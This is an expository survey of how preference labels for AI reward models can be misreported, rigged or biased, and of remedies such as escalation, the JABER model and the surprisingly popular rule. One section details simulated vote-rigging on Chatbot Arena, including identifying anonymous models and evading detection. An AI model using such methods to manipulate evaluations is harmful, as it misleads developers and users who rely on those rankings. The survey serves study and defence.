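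Because of pooling, a false label on one comparison still affects others, but training makes the reward model's predicted choices match the raters' actual choices on average for every feature. The trained model therefore gives each rater the same average satisfaction as a lottery that picks a rater at random for each choice and follows that person's label. In such a lottery, a false label only raises the chance of getting the answer the rater likes less. The proof assumes that raters' satisfaction is a weighted sum of features that the reward model can use, and that the mix of choices is the same in use as in training.

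Real raters are less consistent, especially on close comparisons. Suppose one member of a five-person panel mildly prefers an answer and would honestly choose it 73% of the time. By choosing it 99% of the time instead, the rater raises the lottery's chance of producing that answer by about five percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that with noisy labels, raters can always gain by exaggerating more, so pooled RLHF is not strategyproof. The difference from the deterministic case shrinks exponentially as raters' preferences become clearer.

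The two papers are therefore compatible. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' analysis, the consistency of raters' choices shows how strongly they prefer an answer, so they can misreport that strength. With deterministic labels, a rater can report only which answer is better.

The effect of misreporting also depends on how the developer uses the scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues' model chooses between answers with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, while the methods examined by Kleine Buening and colleagues search for the single best policy. In the example with three answers, the false labels leave A with seven wins and move two of B's wins to C. A model that followed the fitted probabilities would choose A no more often than before, but C more often and B less often, which A's supporters would regret. They gain only if the developer always uses the top-scoring answer, and stronger optimisation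 brings a model closer to doing that.

A strategyproof vote can still give a poor result, because it doesn't account for how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the random-rater lottery can lose almost all the achievable satisfaction when a few people feel strongly and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. They also calculate the loss for preferences fitted to real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and find that it is limited in all four datasets. These calculations do not test whether people would misreport.

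### Vote rigging on public comparison sites

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes. These votes are preference labels, but an attacker there wants to change the ranking of existing models rather than influence how a new one is trained.

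Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated such attacks using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, without casting rigged votes on the live site. An attacker who votes only when a favoured model appears makes slow progress, because any one model appears in only about 1% of comparisons. But the site pools all the votes, so a vote between two other models can also help, for example by lowering the score of a rival just above the favoured model.

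In a simulation, an attacker who could see the models' names cast 20,000 rigged votes to raise a favoured model's ranking. The model rose about ten places on average when the attacker voted on every comparison, and four when the attacker voted only on comparisons that included it. It rose five or six places even when it never appeared in the comparisons the attacker voted on.

On the real Chatbot Arena site, an attacker has to work out which models wrote the answers. Min and colleagues trained a classifier to do this and tested it there on answers from three models. It identified the right model for 22 to 30 of every 30 answers, depending on the model and the prompts. In a smaller simulation with hidden names, the attack raised models an average of five places when the attacker had the past votes and three when the attacker had only the published scores.

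The tested defences helped only partly. One filter discarded votes for models expected to lose based on past results. Even at the filter's strictest setting, the favoured model rose six or seven places, and the filter would also discard honest votes for a weaker model that happened to give the better answer. Another defence tried to detect users with unusual voting patterns. Attackers who cast about 20% of their votes normally cut the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of their gain.

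Later work suggests that smaller leaderboards are more vulnerable. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) considers attackers who choose which models to nominate or which languages to write prompts in, as well as how to vote. According to the paper, its attacks should work on leaderboards with around 100,000 votes, such as LMArena's rankings for code and search, but would need more manipulation on the main text leaderboard, which has over 5 million. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) finds similar fragility on other platforms, including ones for vision and web design. It tests the effect of removing a few votes, which shows how close the rankings are, but ordinary voters could not do this.

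These studies used recorded votes and simulations, so they show what attackers could do, not how often anyone has tried. Actual manipulation is harder to establish because, as the detection tests suggest, rigged votes can look much like honest ones. The results also do not transfer directly to paid raters. A labelling company can check identities, limit how many comparisons each person judges and assign comparisons at random. But a training dataset may contain only a few hundred comparisons on a sensitive subject, and a small group of raters could supply a large share of those labels.

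### Honest raters can still share a bias

A strategyproof rule gives raters no reason to misstate what they want, but what they want may differ from what the label is meant to measure. If a developer asks which answer is more accurate, and a rater wants the model to favour a political party, the rule gives that rater no reason to choose the more accurate answer over one that favours the party.

The median limits the influence of a few extreme reports, but it doesn't correct an honest mistake that every rater makes. Suppose the five raters' ideal scores for warmth would be 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 if they considered only what helps users, but they each add a point because they find warm answers more pleasant to read. The scores become 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and both the median and the average rise from 4 to 5.

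With the median method for reward models, a small shared bias can reverse the model's behaviour even when every rater reports honestly and none could get a result they liked better by lying. Suppose five raters' weights on length should be −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The median is −0.2, so the method makes answers as short as possible. If the raters share a liking for answers that look thorough, and this adds 0.3 to every weight, the median becomes 0.1 and the method makes answers as long as possible.

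## Sending disputed labels to larger panels

A developer who buys the same number of labels for every comparison spends much of the money on easy ones. Escalation means sending a comparison to more or different raters after a first judgement, so that the extra labels go to comparisons where the first raters seemed unsure. Suppose three raters judge each comparison, and whenever they split 2–1, a new panel of seven decides alone. If every rater is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the final label is right 97.6% of the time, and each comparison uses an average of 6.4 labels. Assigning seven raters to every comparison would use more labels, and the majority label would be right 96.7% of the time.

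The developer has to decide what triggers escalation, who judges next and when to stop. In this example, a split vote triggers escalation, the new raters come from the same pool, and the process stops after one step. All three choices can go wrong if the raters in the pool share a bias.

### What can trigger escalation

Disagreement is the easiest trigger for escalation to use, because the developer already has the votes. Escalating split votes can work well when most errors are random or come from a minority of raters, as in the Taobao simulations, where sending split votes to experienced jurors prevented many of the verdict changes caused by juror bias.

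Low confidence in a label can also trigger escalation. A reward model might put the chance that raters prefer answer A at 52%, or a program might calculate from the votes so far that a label is probably right but not certain. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, describe two systems of this kind. CLARA adjusts the number of reviews as its confidence in a label changes, and CAL collects cheap repeated labels and passes selected items to experts. A reward model can flag a doubtful comparison before anyone has judged it, but it learns from earlier raters' labels, so its confidence will be high wherever those raters shared a strong bias.

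A random audit selects comparisons regardless of votes or confidence. Auditing one comparison in twenty leaves 95% of the errors uncorrected, but random auditing is the only one of these triggers that checks unanimous labels at the same rate as contested ones. It can therefore show how often unanimous raters are wrong, provided the auditor does not share their bias.

Courts rely mostly on appeals by the losing party, who knows the case and has a reason to object. Preference labelling usually has no losing party, because nobody loses money over a rater's choice and the model's eventual users don't know that the comparison took place. A developer could let outvoted raters appeal, but they would need some reward for doing so. Appeals would also miss any mistake that all the raters make, since none of them would be outvoted.

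### When the first raters agree on the wrong answer

If a strong cue misleads each of three raters with probability 0.9, all three choose the wrong answer with probability 0.9³, or 73%. Because they agree, a disagreement trigger doesn't send the comparison to the larger panel. On ordinary comparisons, where each rater is right 80% of the time, the trigger sends 48% to the larger panel. The table also includes the weaker cue from the earlier example, which lowers accuracy to 40%.

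| Comparison | All three right | Split 2–1 | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (80% accuracy) | 51.2% | 48.0% | 0.8% |
| Weak cue (40% accuracy) | 6.4% | 72.0% | 21.6% |
| Strong cue (10% accuracy) | 0.1% | 27.0% | 72.9% |

The trigger catches most comparisons with a weak cue but misses most of those with a strong one. If a fifth of all comparisons contain the strong cue and the rest are ordinary, 27% of the unanimous labels are wrong. Assuming independent raters with 80% accuracy, the calculated confidence in every unanimous label would be 98.5%, so a confidence trigger based on the votes would miss these errors too.

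Escalation can even lower accuracy on the misleading comparisons it does catch. Three raters facing the strong cue reach the right majority 2.8% of the time, nearly always by a 2–1 vote. Escalation sends those split votes to the panel of seven, which the same cue misleads, and accuracy falls to 0.2%. A bigger panel from the same pool only brings the result closer to the error floor.

Stopping rules have a similar weakness. Suppose the developer keeps adding raters until one answer leads by two votes. On ordinary comparisons, this takes 2.9 votes on average and gives the right answer 94% of the time. With the strong cue, it takes 2.4 votes and gives the wrong answer 99% of the time. The rule collects the fewest votes on the comparisons where raters are most badly misled, because they agree quickly.

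### How Kleros handles appeals

An appeal in Kleros costs the average juror fee times the number of jurors on the new panel. Because each panel is more than twice the size of the last, taking a case from three jurors to 31 requires three appeals and 53 additional juror fees. Lesaege and colleagues expect the rising fees to keep most parties from appealing more than a few times, while the possibility of a large panel makes it harder to bribe a small one.

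In the simplest version, the party who appeals pays the fee and does not get it back, even after winning, so appeals make sense only for valuable disputes. Alternatively, each side deposits the jurors' fees plus an extra stake. The losing side's deposit pays the jurors, and its stake goes to the winning side. If only one side raises the money, it wins without another vote. This would favour rich parties if they had to pay alone, so Kleros lets outsiders fund either side and share the other side's stake if the side they funded wins.

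Outside funding could in principle give preference labelling the appeals it lacks. Anyone who thought a label was wrong could put up money to challenge it, whether or not they had been on the panel. Kleros reports that in its pilot, a community member appealed the case in which a bribed result had survived two rounds. But outsiders have reason to fund an appeal only if they expect a later panel to side with them. If everybody knows that raters like long answers, someone who can see that a long answer gives bad advice would still probably lose money by challenging a label that favours it. Lesaege and colleagues also admit that funding does not make appeals accessible to everyone. The funders as a group lose the jurors' fees, so both sides will usually find backers only when people disagree considerably about who will win.

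Appeals in Kleros can change the type of juror as well as the number. Once a panel exceeds a set size, the next appeal goes to a parent court, whose jurors are more numerous but less specialised. A case about website quality might move from web developers to jurors with a general knowledge of technology. Under the highest court's policy, jurors should uphold the lower ruling if they lack the skills to judge the case and see no sign of an attack. A large appeal panel may therefore defer to the small one on a technical question instead of checking its ruling.

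In 2021 the designers also planned to send an appeal straight to the parent court if the last vote was so lopsided that the winning answer almost certainly reflected the general opinion of that court's jurors. For example, if the average juror had at most a 50% chance of favouring the winner, a panel of seven would vote for it unanimously less than 1% of the time. The same rule would suit preference labels, because a developer who still has doubts after a unanimous vote learns more from a different pool of raters than from more raters in the same pool.

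Small pools also run out of new people. One dispute in the pilot went through five appeals, the most the system then allowed, and its last round had 122 votes. According to Kleros, the tokens in the pilot came from only 49 addresses, so many of those votes belonged to jurors who held more than one.

### Paying early jurors by the final outcome

Kleros pays the jurors in every round according to the final outcome, so a lone dissenter can gain a good deal from an appeal. On a three-person panel with a fee of f per juror and a deposit of D that each can lose, the dissenter collects all three fees and both colleagues' deposits, or 3f + 2D, if the final panel agrees with them. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect.

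It can make dissent profitable even when the dissenter will probably lose. Suppose a juror expects both colleagues to choose answer A, thinks B is right, and puts the chance that B eventually wins at π. The average payoffs are

dissenting: π(3f + 2D) − (1 − π)D

agreeing: (1 − π)f − πD.

Dissenting pays more than agreeing whenever π is above one quarter, whatever the fee and deposit are. If raters were simply paid for agreeing, a rater who expected both colleagues to choose A would always earn more by choosing A too.

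How much this helps depends on who decides the appeal. In the earlier example, 60% of raters choose an answer with dangerous advice because it is long. If someone always appeals and a panel of seven from the same pool makes the final decision, it picks the safer answer 29% of the time, which is often enough that a careful rater should dissent. With a final panel of 15, the chance drops to 21%, and the careful rater earns more by following the others. The larger panel removes the incentive for honesty here because its majority is more likely to share the pool's bias.

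### How a UMA dispute reaches a vote

In UMA, people who object to a proposed answer decide whether to escalate it. In a 2026 case, Polymarket had offered a bet on whether Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by May 31. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026), traders challenged two successive proposals of "No", and the question went to UMA's token holders, who could vote "No", "Yes" or "Too Early".

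Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31 but disclosed the sale on June 1, after the deadline. Nobody disputed that the sale had happened, and those who had bet on "Yes" argued that its date counted. Polymarket added a note to the market saying that confirmation after the deadline did not qualify, although, as Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) points out, the question referred to the sale and not its announcement. Trading on the market had exceeded $60 million.

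Other contested bets also depended on wording. Protos describes a bet on whether an outfit worn by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, counted as a suit. Several news outlets called it one, but the market resolved to "No". Another bet was on whether a US government department would cut $3 billion in diversity contracts, and its rules named a website as the source. The website showed more than $3 billion, but the figure rested on false claims by the department, so voters had to decide whether to follow the rules or the facts. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, June 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement with Iran could satisfy a requirement for "permanent" peace.

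Adding voters can only show which reading of a question is more popular, not what the question should have meant. A developer whose raters disagree over whether "helpful" includes a warm tone has the same problem, but can more easily fix it by rewriting the instructions and asking again. Polymarket cannot easily do that after people have placed their bets.

### Concentrated votes and interested voters

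The final vote may represent fewer people than its size suggests. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis, published in Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, found that the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes in most disputes. Even if all voters judged independently, a vote split this way would be no more stable than one among forty people with equal votes. Crypto Valley Journal reports that in March 2025 one participant used 25% of the voting power to settle a $7 million contract questionably. Under the same assumption of independence, a vote with one participant at 25% is equivalent to one among at most sixteen people with equal votes.

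UMA requires an answer to win 65% of all deposited tokens. This makes it harder for one large holder to force an answer through, but easier for that holder to block one. If someone with a quarter of the tokens opposes an answer, the answer needs 87% of the remaining tokens to win.

Many voters also have money on the result. The *Journal* linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had a financial stake in the bet in more than 300 disputes over the past year, or nearly one in five. UMA does not prohibit this. Its penalty for voting with the minority may be small next to a large bet, and a holder with enough tokens can swing the vote without bribing anyone.

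These figures show that UMA's voters have the means and sometimes the motive to decide a case in their own favour, but not how often they have done so. A spokesman for the foundation behind UMA told the newspaper that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from traders who had lost money. A Polymarket spokeswoman said only 0.2% of contracts reach a UMA vote, though those are the disputed ones.

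Mint also reports that token holders debate disputes on the chat platform Discord and share supporting links. Sealed votes hide how each person voted, but everyone can still read a persuasive post by a large holder before voting. For preference labels, the obvious precautions would be to give each rater one vote and to keep anyone with a stake in a model off panels that judge its answers.

### A model that keeps two explanations open

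Yang and Liwang's team built JABER (Joint Alias-Preserving Belief for Evidence Routing) to address errors that a disagreement trigger misses because the judges agree. When several judges approve a label, it may be right, or they may share a bias that favours a wrong label. JABER calculates the probability of each explanation and uses the result to choose the next step.

Suppose a rater has chosen the longer of two answers. The developer can take one of five actions:

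- Accept the label.
- Inspect it, by asking another person or model whether the label is right.
- Relabel, by asking for a new choice between the answers. If it differs from the current label, it replaces it.
- Arbitrate, by sending the comparison to a more reliable and expensive judge, whose decision is final.
- Leave the comparison unresolved.

The developer cannot observe z, which is 1 if the current label is right and 0 if it is wrong, or ξ, a list with one entry for each type of bias, such as a preference for length or for the answer shown first. Entry ξ_k is 1 if bias k is influencing the judges on this comparison and 0 if it isn't. The developer can see that one answer is longer, but not whether the judges are responding to its length. In the model, an active bias stays active for as long as the comparison is under review.

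Each new judgement e is +1 if it supports the current label and −1 if it opposes it. Its probability is

P(e | z, ξ) = σ(e × [(2z − 1)w_a + Σ φ_{a,k} ξ_k r_k]),

where σ is the logistic function used in the Bradley-Terry model. The number w_a measures how well action a separates right labels from wrong ones without any bias. The cue's direction and strength are r_k, which runs from −1 (strongly against the current label) to +1 (strongly in its favour). The last number, φ_{a,k}, measures how much bias k affects that action, so a model judge used for inspection can be more sensitive to length than an expert used for arbitration.

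With one type of bias, we write d for its total push towards the current label. If an inspection has w = 1 and d = 2, a right label without bias passes 73% of the time, because σ(1) = 0.73. A wrong label without bias passes 27% of the time, but bias raises its total from −1 to −1 + 2 = 1, so it also passes 73% of the time. Whenever d = 2w, a right label without bias and a wrong label with bias produce exactly the same pattern of approvals.

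### How repeated approval creates false certainty

A program that ignores bias treats each approval as independent evidence. It adds w to the log-odds that the label is right after every pass and subtracts w after every failure. If the label is in fact wrong and the bias is active, the average change per inspection is

w × [2σ(d − w) − 1].

This is positive whenever d is greater than w, meaning the bias is strong enough for a wrong label to pass more than half the time. By the law of large numbers, the log-odds then grow without limit, so the program's confidence in the wrong label approaches 1. In the example, each inspection adds 0.46 to the log-odds on average.

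Yang and colleagues prove that exact updating avoids this. Suppose the developer starts with a 60% probability that the label is right and, independently, a 30% probability that the bias is active. The table follows the four possible explanations through ten inspections, with seven passes and three failures. The last column gives the long-run result if either of the first two explanations is true.

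| Explanation | At the start | Chance of passing | After ten inspections | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, no bias | 42% | 73% | 76.2% | 77.8% |
| Wrong label, bias | 12% | 73% | 21.8% | 22.2% |
| Wrong label, no bias | 28% | 27% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Right label, bias | 18% | 95% | 1.1% | 0% |

Inspections gradually rule out the last two explanations, which predict different pass rates. They cannot separate the first two, so the ratio between those stays at 42 to 12. The probability that the label is right therefore settles at

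(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.78,

however many inspections follow. A program that ignored the bias would already be 98.8% confident after these ten.

The figure of 0.78 depends partly on the developer's starting assumptions. If the initial probability of bias were 60% instead of 30%, the same inspections would give 0.5. As in the earlier example of identical votes with opposite answers, the votes alone are not enough to determine the answer, and JABER needs a prior estimate of how common the bias is.

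A near match between the two pass rates is almost as bad as an exact match, which would be a coincidence. If d is 2.2 instead of 2, a wrong label with bias passes 77% of the time instead of 73%, and it would take about 800 inspections on average to shift the odds between the two explanations by a factor of 20.

### When a fresh label helps

A new label can break the tie if the new judge responds differently to the bias. Suppose relabelling has w = 1.2 and d = 0.8, making it slightly more accurate than an inspection and much less sensitive to length. The new label then agrees with the current one 77% of the time if the current label is right and there is no bias, but only 40% of the time if the current label is wrong and the bias is active.

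If the original label has a 78% chance of being right, a fresh label that agrees with it raises that to 87%, and one that disagrees lowers it to 58%. A second fresh label that also disagrees lowers it to 34%. The model's rule replaces the original label after the first disagreement, when the original is still more likely to be right, so accepting the replacement at once would be a mistake. JABER takes this into account when it decides whether to continue.

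A fresh label helps when its judge has a different balance between accuracy and bias from the inspector's. Greater accuracy alone is not enough. A judge with w = 2 and d = 4 is better than the inspector at judging unbiased comparisons but twice as sensitive to the cue, so it would again give the two explanations identical pass rates. Yang and colleagues prove that, at the point where inspections are useless, a fresh label favours the true explanation on average unless its accuracy and bias both differ from the inspector's by the same factor. A bigger model from the same family could easily differ in this way, and its labels would then not help.

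JABER looks several steps ahead and chooses the action with the lowest expected total of judgement costs and penalties for wrong or unresolved labels. The calculation needs the probability that errors and bias occur together, not just the probability of each. Suppose both have a probability of 50%. If nearly all the wrong labels are biased, inspections cannot expose them, and in one worked example relabelling is the best first step. If nearly all the wrong labels are unbiased, inspections expose them cheaply and come first. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of biases and steps, so the exact version suits only small problems.

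### How JABER performed

The first tests used judgements simulated from JABER's own formula, with all its parameters known. When a wrong label cost 80 times as much as an inspection, JABER's expected losses were on average 4.65% lower than those of a version that tracked error and bias separately. Planning several steps ahead rather than one reduced losses by 10.05%. These gains were modest and came in favourable conditions, but JABER usually kept an advantage when given somewhat inaccurate parameters or judgements generated from a different curve.

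Lower losses did not always mean fewer mistakes. In one setting with two biases and an even chance that the first label was right, JABER accepted wrong labels 4.5% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the program that ignored bias. When the penalty for an error was only 20 times the cost of an inspection, JABER saved on inspections by checking less and accepted wrong labels 26.4% of the time, compared with 22.1% for the other program.

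Yang and colleagues then tried real model judges on 40 factual claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. They made eight of the initial labels wrong and gave the inspecting and relabelling models a shared background account that could be misleading. The arbitrating model did not see the account and searched for its own evidence. In one case, the account gave a publication date for *The Hobbit* that was a day too late. Inspection and relabelling both supported the wrong answer, and JABER estimated a 76% chance that this answer was right. Because an error would have carried a large penalty, JABER still sent the claim to arbitration, which restored the correct label.

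JABER made no errors on the 40 claims, and the program that ignored bias made one. With so few claims, JABER's true error rate could be as high as about 7%. A simple rule that relabelled every claim and went to arbitration after any disagreement also made no errors, though JABER's total loss was 30% lower. A fixed order of inspections and relabelling, chosen in advance with JABER's own model, did exactly as well as JABER, so choosing each step in response to the last brought no benefit here. The researchers had chosen the main loss setting partly because JABER did well in it on development claims. With lower penalties for errors, JABER's losses were 19% higher than those of the version that tracked error and bias separately.

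Poor parameter estimates can make JABER too cautious. In a test on health questions, the relabelling model was given two passages with opposite conclusions. Its accuracy was estimated at about 73% from twenty practice questions, which was too low to justify the risk, so JABER left every case unresolved. The model was right on 80% of the test questions, and when relabelling was cheap, accepting its answers would have cost less than leaving the cases unresolved.

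The result closest to preference labelling comes from LLMBar, a dataset of paired answers with human preferences as the reference. On 98 pairs designed to mislead judges, one model made the first choice and six others checked it. They supported its choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong. The second figure is uncertain because only 18 of the first choices were wrong, but the two rates are nearly equal, as they would be if the checks revealed nothing. Paying for more checks cost more than accepting the first label.

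## Detecting and correcting a bias that raters share

A panel that shares a bias can cast the same votes as a panel that is right, and Yang and colleagues proved that even repeated checks may not distinguish the two. To distinguish them, a developer has to add something other than more votes of the same kind. This could be an altered answer, a prediction of how other people will vote, a verified label, an assumption about how the bias spreads, or raters with different leanings.

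### Changing one feature of an answer

Suppose raters usually choose the longer answer in comparisons like the one about sleep. The developer cuts the longer answers to the length of the shorter ones without removing any advice, and assigns raters at random to the original or the edited comparisons. If the long answers win 70% of the original comparisons and 58% of the edited ones, the extra length added 12 percentage points to their win rate. With 200 labels in each group, the standard error of that difference is just under 5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The order of the answers is the easiest feature to test, because swapping them leaves their text unchanged.

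*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used edited answers to test ways of combining scores from model judges. One set of edits added emojis or formatting, and another added a fake citation. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average of the judges' scores moved by 0.51 points after the decoration and 0.33 after the citation, while a majority vote on the score moved by 0.92 and 0.82. These figures don't show whether the edits raised or lowered the scores. A smaller change is not always better, because a fake citation makes an answer worse and a good judge who spotted it would lower the score.

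Few edits to an answer change only one thing. Shortening it may also remove an example that helped the reader. Confidence is even harder to edit, because stating a well-established fact hesitantly makes the answer worse, so a drop in its votes would not be evidence of bias.

The test also covers only the cues that someone thought to edit. A developer who checks length, order and formatting will not learn whether raters favor answers that begin by complimenting the user.

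### Subtracting the effect of a cue

Once a developer has measured a cue's effect, the reward model can allow for it. One method adds a length term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ(l_A − l_B)),

where σ is the logistic function, l is an answer's length, and γ is the effect of each unit of extra length. After fitting the model, the developer drops the length term and keeps only the scores r. A length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that relies on a model judge, uses an adjustment of this kind.

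γ is difficult to estimate. An estimate from ordinary preference data can include the value of the extra material in longer answers. In the example, a 70% win rate corresponds to a score difference of 0.85. The edited answers still won 58% of the time, a difference of 0.32, so length accounts for only about 0.52. A developer who attributed the full 0.85 to length would remove the longer answers' real advantage along with the bias.

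Using the edited comparisons to set γ avoids this mistake, but only if length has a similar effect in other comparisons. A linear term would be wrong for the raters in *Cheems*, who favoured moderately longer answers but not much longer ones. The developer also has to keep any length preference that the label is meant to measure, such as users preferring brief answers to simple questions.

### The surprisingly popular answer

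Raters can also supply extra information by predicting one another's answers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people for their own answer and for the share of others they expected to give each answer. Their rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. With two options, this only requires comparing one option's actual share of votes with the average prediction for it (*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, 2021).

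The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and historic city. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect most people to get it wrong. According to RetailWire, only a third of a group of MIT students answered correctly, but the group had predicted that just 23% would, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

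To explain why this works, Prelec and colleagues imagine two possible worlds. Philadelphia is the capital in only one of them, and people don't know which world they are in. People start out believing there is a 7/12 chance that it is the capital. If it were, 20 people in 21 would say yes, and if it weren't, two in three still would. Everyone knows these numbers and treats their own answer as evidence.

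By Bayes' rule, a person who says yes is then 2/3 confident and expects a "yes" share of

2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7.

A person who says "no" is 5/6 confident and expects a "yes" share of 5/7. In the real world, where two thirds say "yes", the average prediction is 2/3 × 6/7 + 1/3 × 5/7, or about 81%. The actual share is 67%, which is below the prediction, so the rule picks "no".

The second question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. The researchers chose the numbers so that the votes and the confidence are the same as for Philadelphia and only the predictions differ.

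| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of "yes" | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

No rule that uses only votes and confidence can answer both questions correctly. The predictions help because each one falls between the share of "yes" votes in the real world and the share in the imagined one. The right answer gets a larger share of the votes in the world where it is right, so its actual share is higher than the average prediction.

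### How well the surprisingly popular rule works

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which people also reported their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. For most of the general-knowledge questions, people predicted a split between 40–60 and 60–40, which left the rule few chances to overturn the majority.

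The art study is the closest example of a shared bias. People asked to price an unfamiliar work know that expensive art is rare, so they tend to guess low. This is reasonable for one person, but a vote counts the same common knowledge again for every voter. The average art professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, while a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

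None of these tests used preference labels, but the rule could work on them in the right conditions. Suppose 60% of raters choose a long answer that contains dangerous advice, and they expect 85% of raters to choose it. The other 40%, who noticed the danger, expect 65% to choose it. The average prediction is 77%, so the long answer is less popular than expected and the rule picks the safer one.

The rule fails if the careful raters underestimate how many others the length will impress. If 60% of raters choose the long answer and expect 70% to do so, while the careful 40% expect only 20%, the average prediction is 50%. The long answer is then more popular than predicted, so the rule wrongly selects it. The rule also fails when nobody notices the bias, because there is no informed minority whose predictions could reveal it. Prelec acknowledges in Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that minorities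 can be badly wrong. He recommends the rule for cases where the people who know more also know what others will miss.

The rule is also unreliable with small panels. Suppose the longer answer is better, 80% of raters choose it, and everyone predicts that 75% will. The rule picks correctly with a large panel, but if three raters split 2–1 in favour of the longer answer, its share is 67%, which is below the prediction, so the rule picks the worse answer. With three raters, the rule is wrong unless all three choose the longer answer, so it fails 49% of the time, compared with 10% for a majority vote. A developer would need dozens of raters on each comparison or would have to reserve the rule for a few important ones.

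Raters might also lie about their predictions. Someone who wants an answer to win can predict little support for it, which makes its actual support look surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the Bayesian truth serum to pay people for honest predictions.

On questions of taste, the rule can give an absurd result. If 70% of raters prefer a warm reply to a blunt one but people expect 80% to do so, the rule picks the blunt reply as surprisingly popular only because people misjudged one another's tastes.

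### Verified items

Checking some labels against a trustworthy answer is the most direct way to find a shared bias. A developer can give raters some comparisons with known answers as part of their ordinary work, wait for an outcome that shows which response was better, or ask an expert to investigate. The expert can, for example, run both programs in a coding comparison or look up the dose in a medical one.

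The earlier example in which Dawid-Skene favoured the wrong raters shows how much this can help. Two careful raters always choose the better answer, three others always choose the longer one, and the longer one is better 60% of the time. Suppose each rater judges 50 seeded comparisons, which are randomly selected and have verified answers. The careful raters get all 50 right, and the others get 30 each. A perfect score would produce an infinite weight, so the developer adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each rater's record. The weights are then 3.93 for each careful rater and 0.39 for each of the others.

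One careful rater now outvotes two who follow length. Nine of the ten possible three-person panels include a careful rater, so the final labels are right 96% of the time, compared with 72% for a majority vote and 60% for Dawid-Skene. But if all five raters had followed length, no weighting could have improved the labels. The seeded comparisons would still have shown that 40% of the labels were wrong, but not which ones.

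A random sample may contain too few comparisons with a misleading cue. If one comparison in twenty has such a cue, a hundred checks will include about five. The developer can instead add comparisons in which the longer answer is worse, but must first suspect that raters favor longer answers. The people who verify the answers can also share the bias, in which case they will approve the raters' mistakes.

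Verification is expensive. If an expert check costs as much as 20 ordinary labels, checking one comparison in 20 doubles the cost of a dataset with one label per comparison. The money is best spent on questions of fact, which an expert can settle. No expert can verify that a warm reply is better than a blunt one, but if raters are standing in for the designers, the designers' own choices can serve as the known answers.

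### Answers from models of unequal quality

Seeded comparisons don't suit labels from ordinary users, who write their own prompts and can't be asked to repeat a judgement. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider people who occasionally see two answers in ChatGPT and pick one. To find out which users are paying attention, they suggest generating the two answers with different models, one known to be better than the other.

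They assume that a user chooses the stronger model's answer with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2),

where μ is how often the stronger model gives the better answer and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who tosses a coin to 1 for someone fully attentive. If μ is 0.8, fully attentive users choose the stronger model 80% of the time and coin-tossers 50%. A user who picks the stronger model in 16 of 20 comparisons is then about 47 times as likely to have produced that record by paying attention as by tossing a coin. For a user who picks it in 12 of 20, a coin toss is the likelier explanation by about five to one.

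The developer has to get μ from another source, because an attentive user comparing two similar models can produce the same pattern of votes as a careless user comparing two very different ones. For example, users choose the stronger model 60% of the time if μ is 0.6 and η is 1, but also if μ is 1 and η is 0.2. Cai and Li propose estimating μ from a few tens of comparisons that engineers or language experts have labelled, which takes far less work than verifying every user's prompts.

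This method finds careless users but not biased ones. If the stronger model's answer is also the longer one 80% of the time, a user who looks only at length will choose it 80% of the time and appear fully attentive. Cai and Li also define the better answer by the share of the whole population that prefers it, so a bias that most people share is part of the standard. To test for length bias, a developer would have to choose pairs in which the stronger model wrote the shorter answer.

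### Giving some raters less weight

A developer might also reduce the influence of raters whose habits seem likely to distort the result. Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, do this for raters who answer a large share of the tasks. They divide each vote by the estimated probability that the rater would answer that task, so a vote from a rater with a 50% chance of answering gets a weight of 2, and a vote from one with a 5% chance gets a weight of 20.

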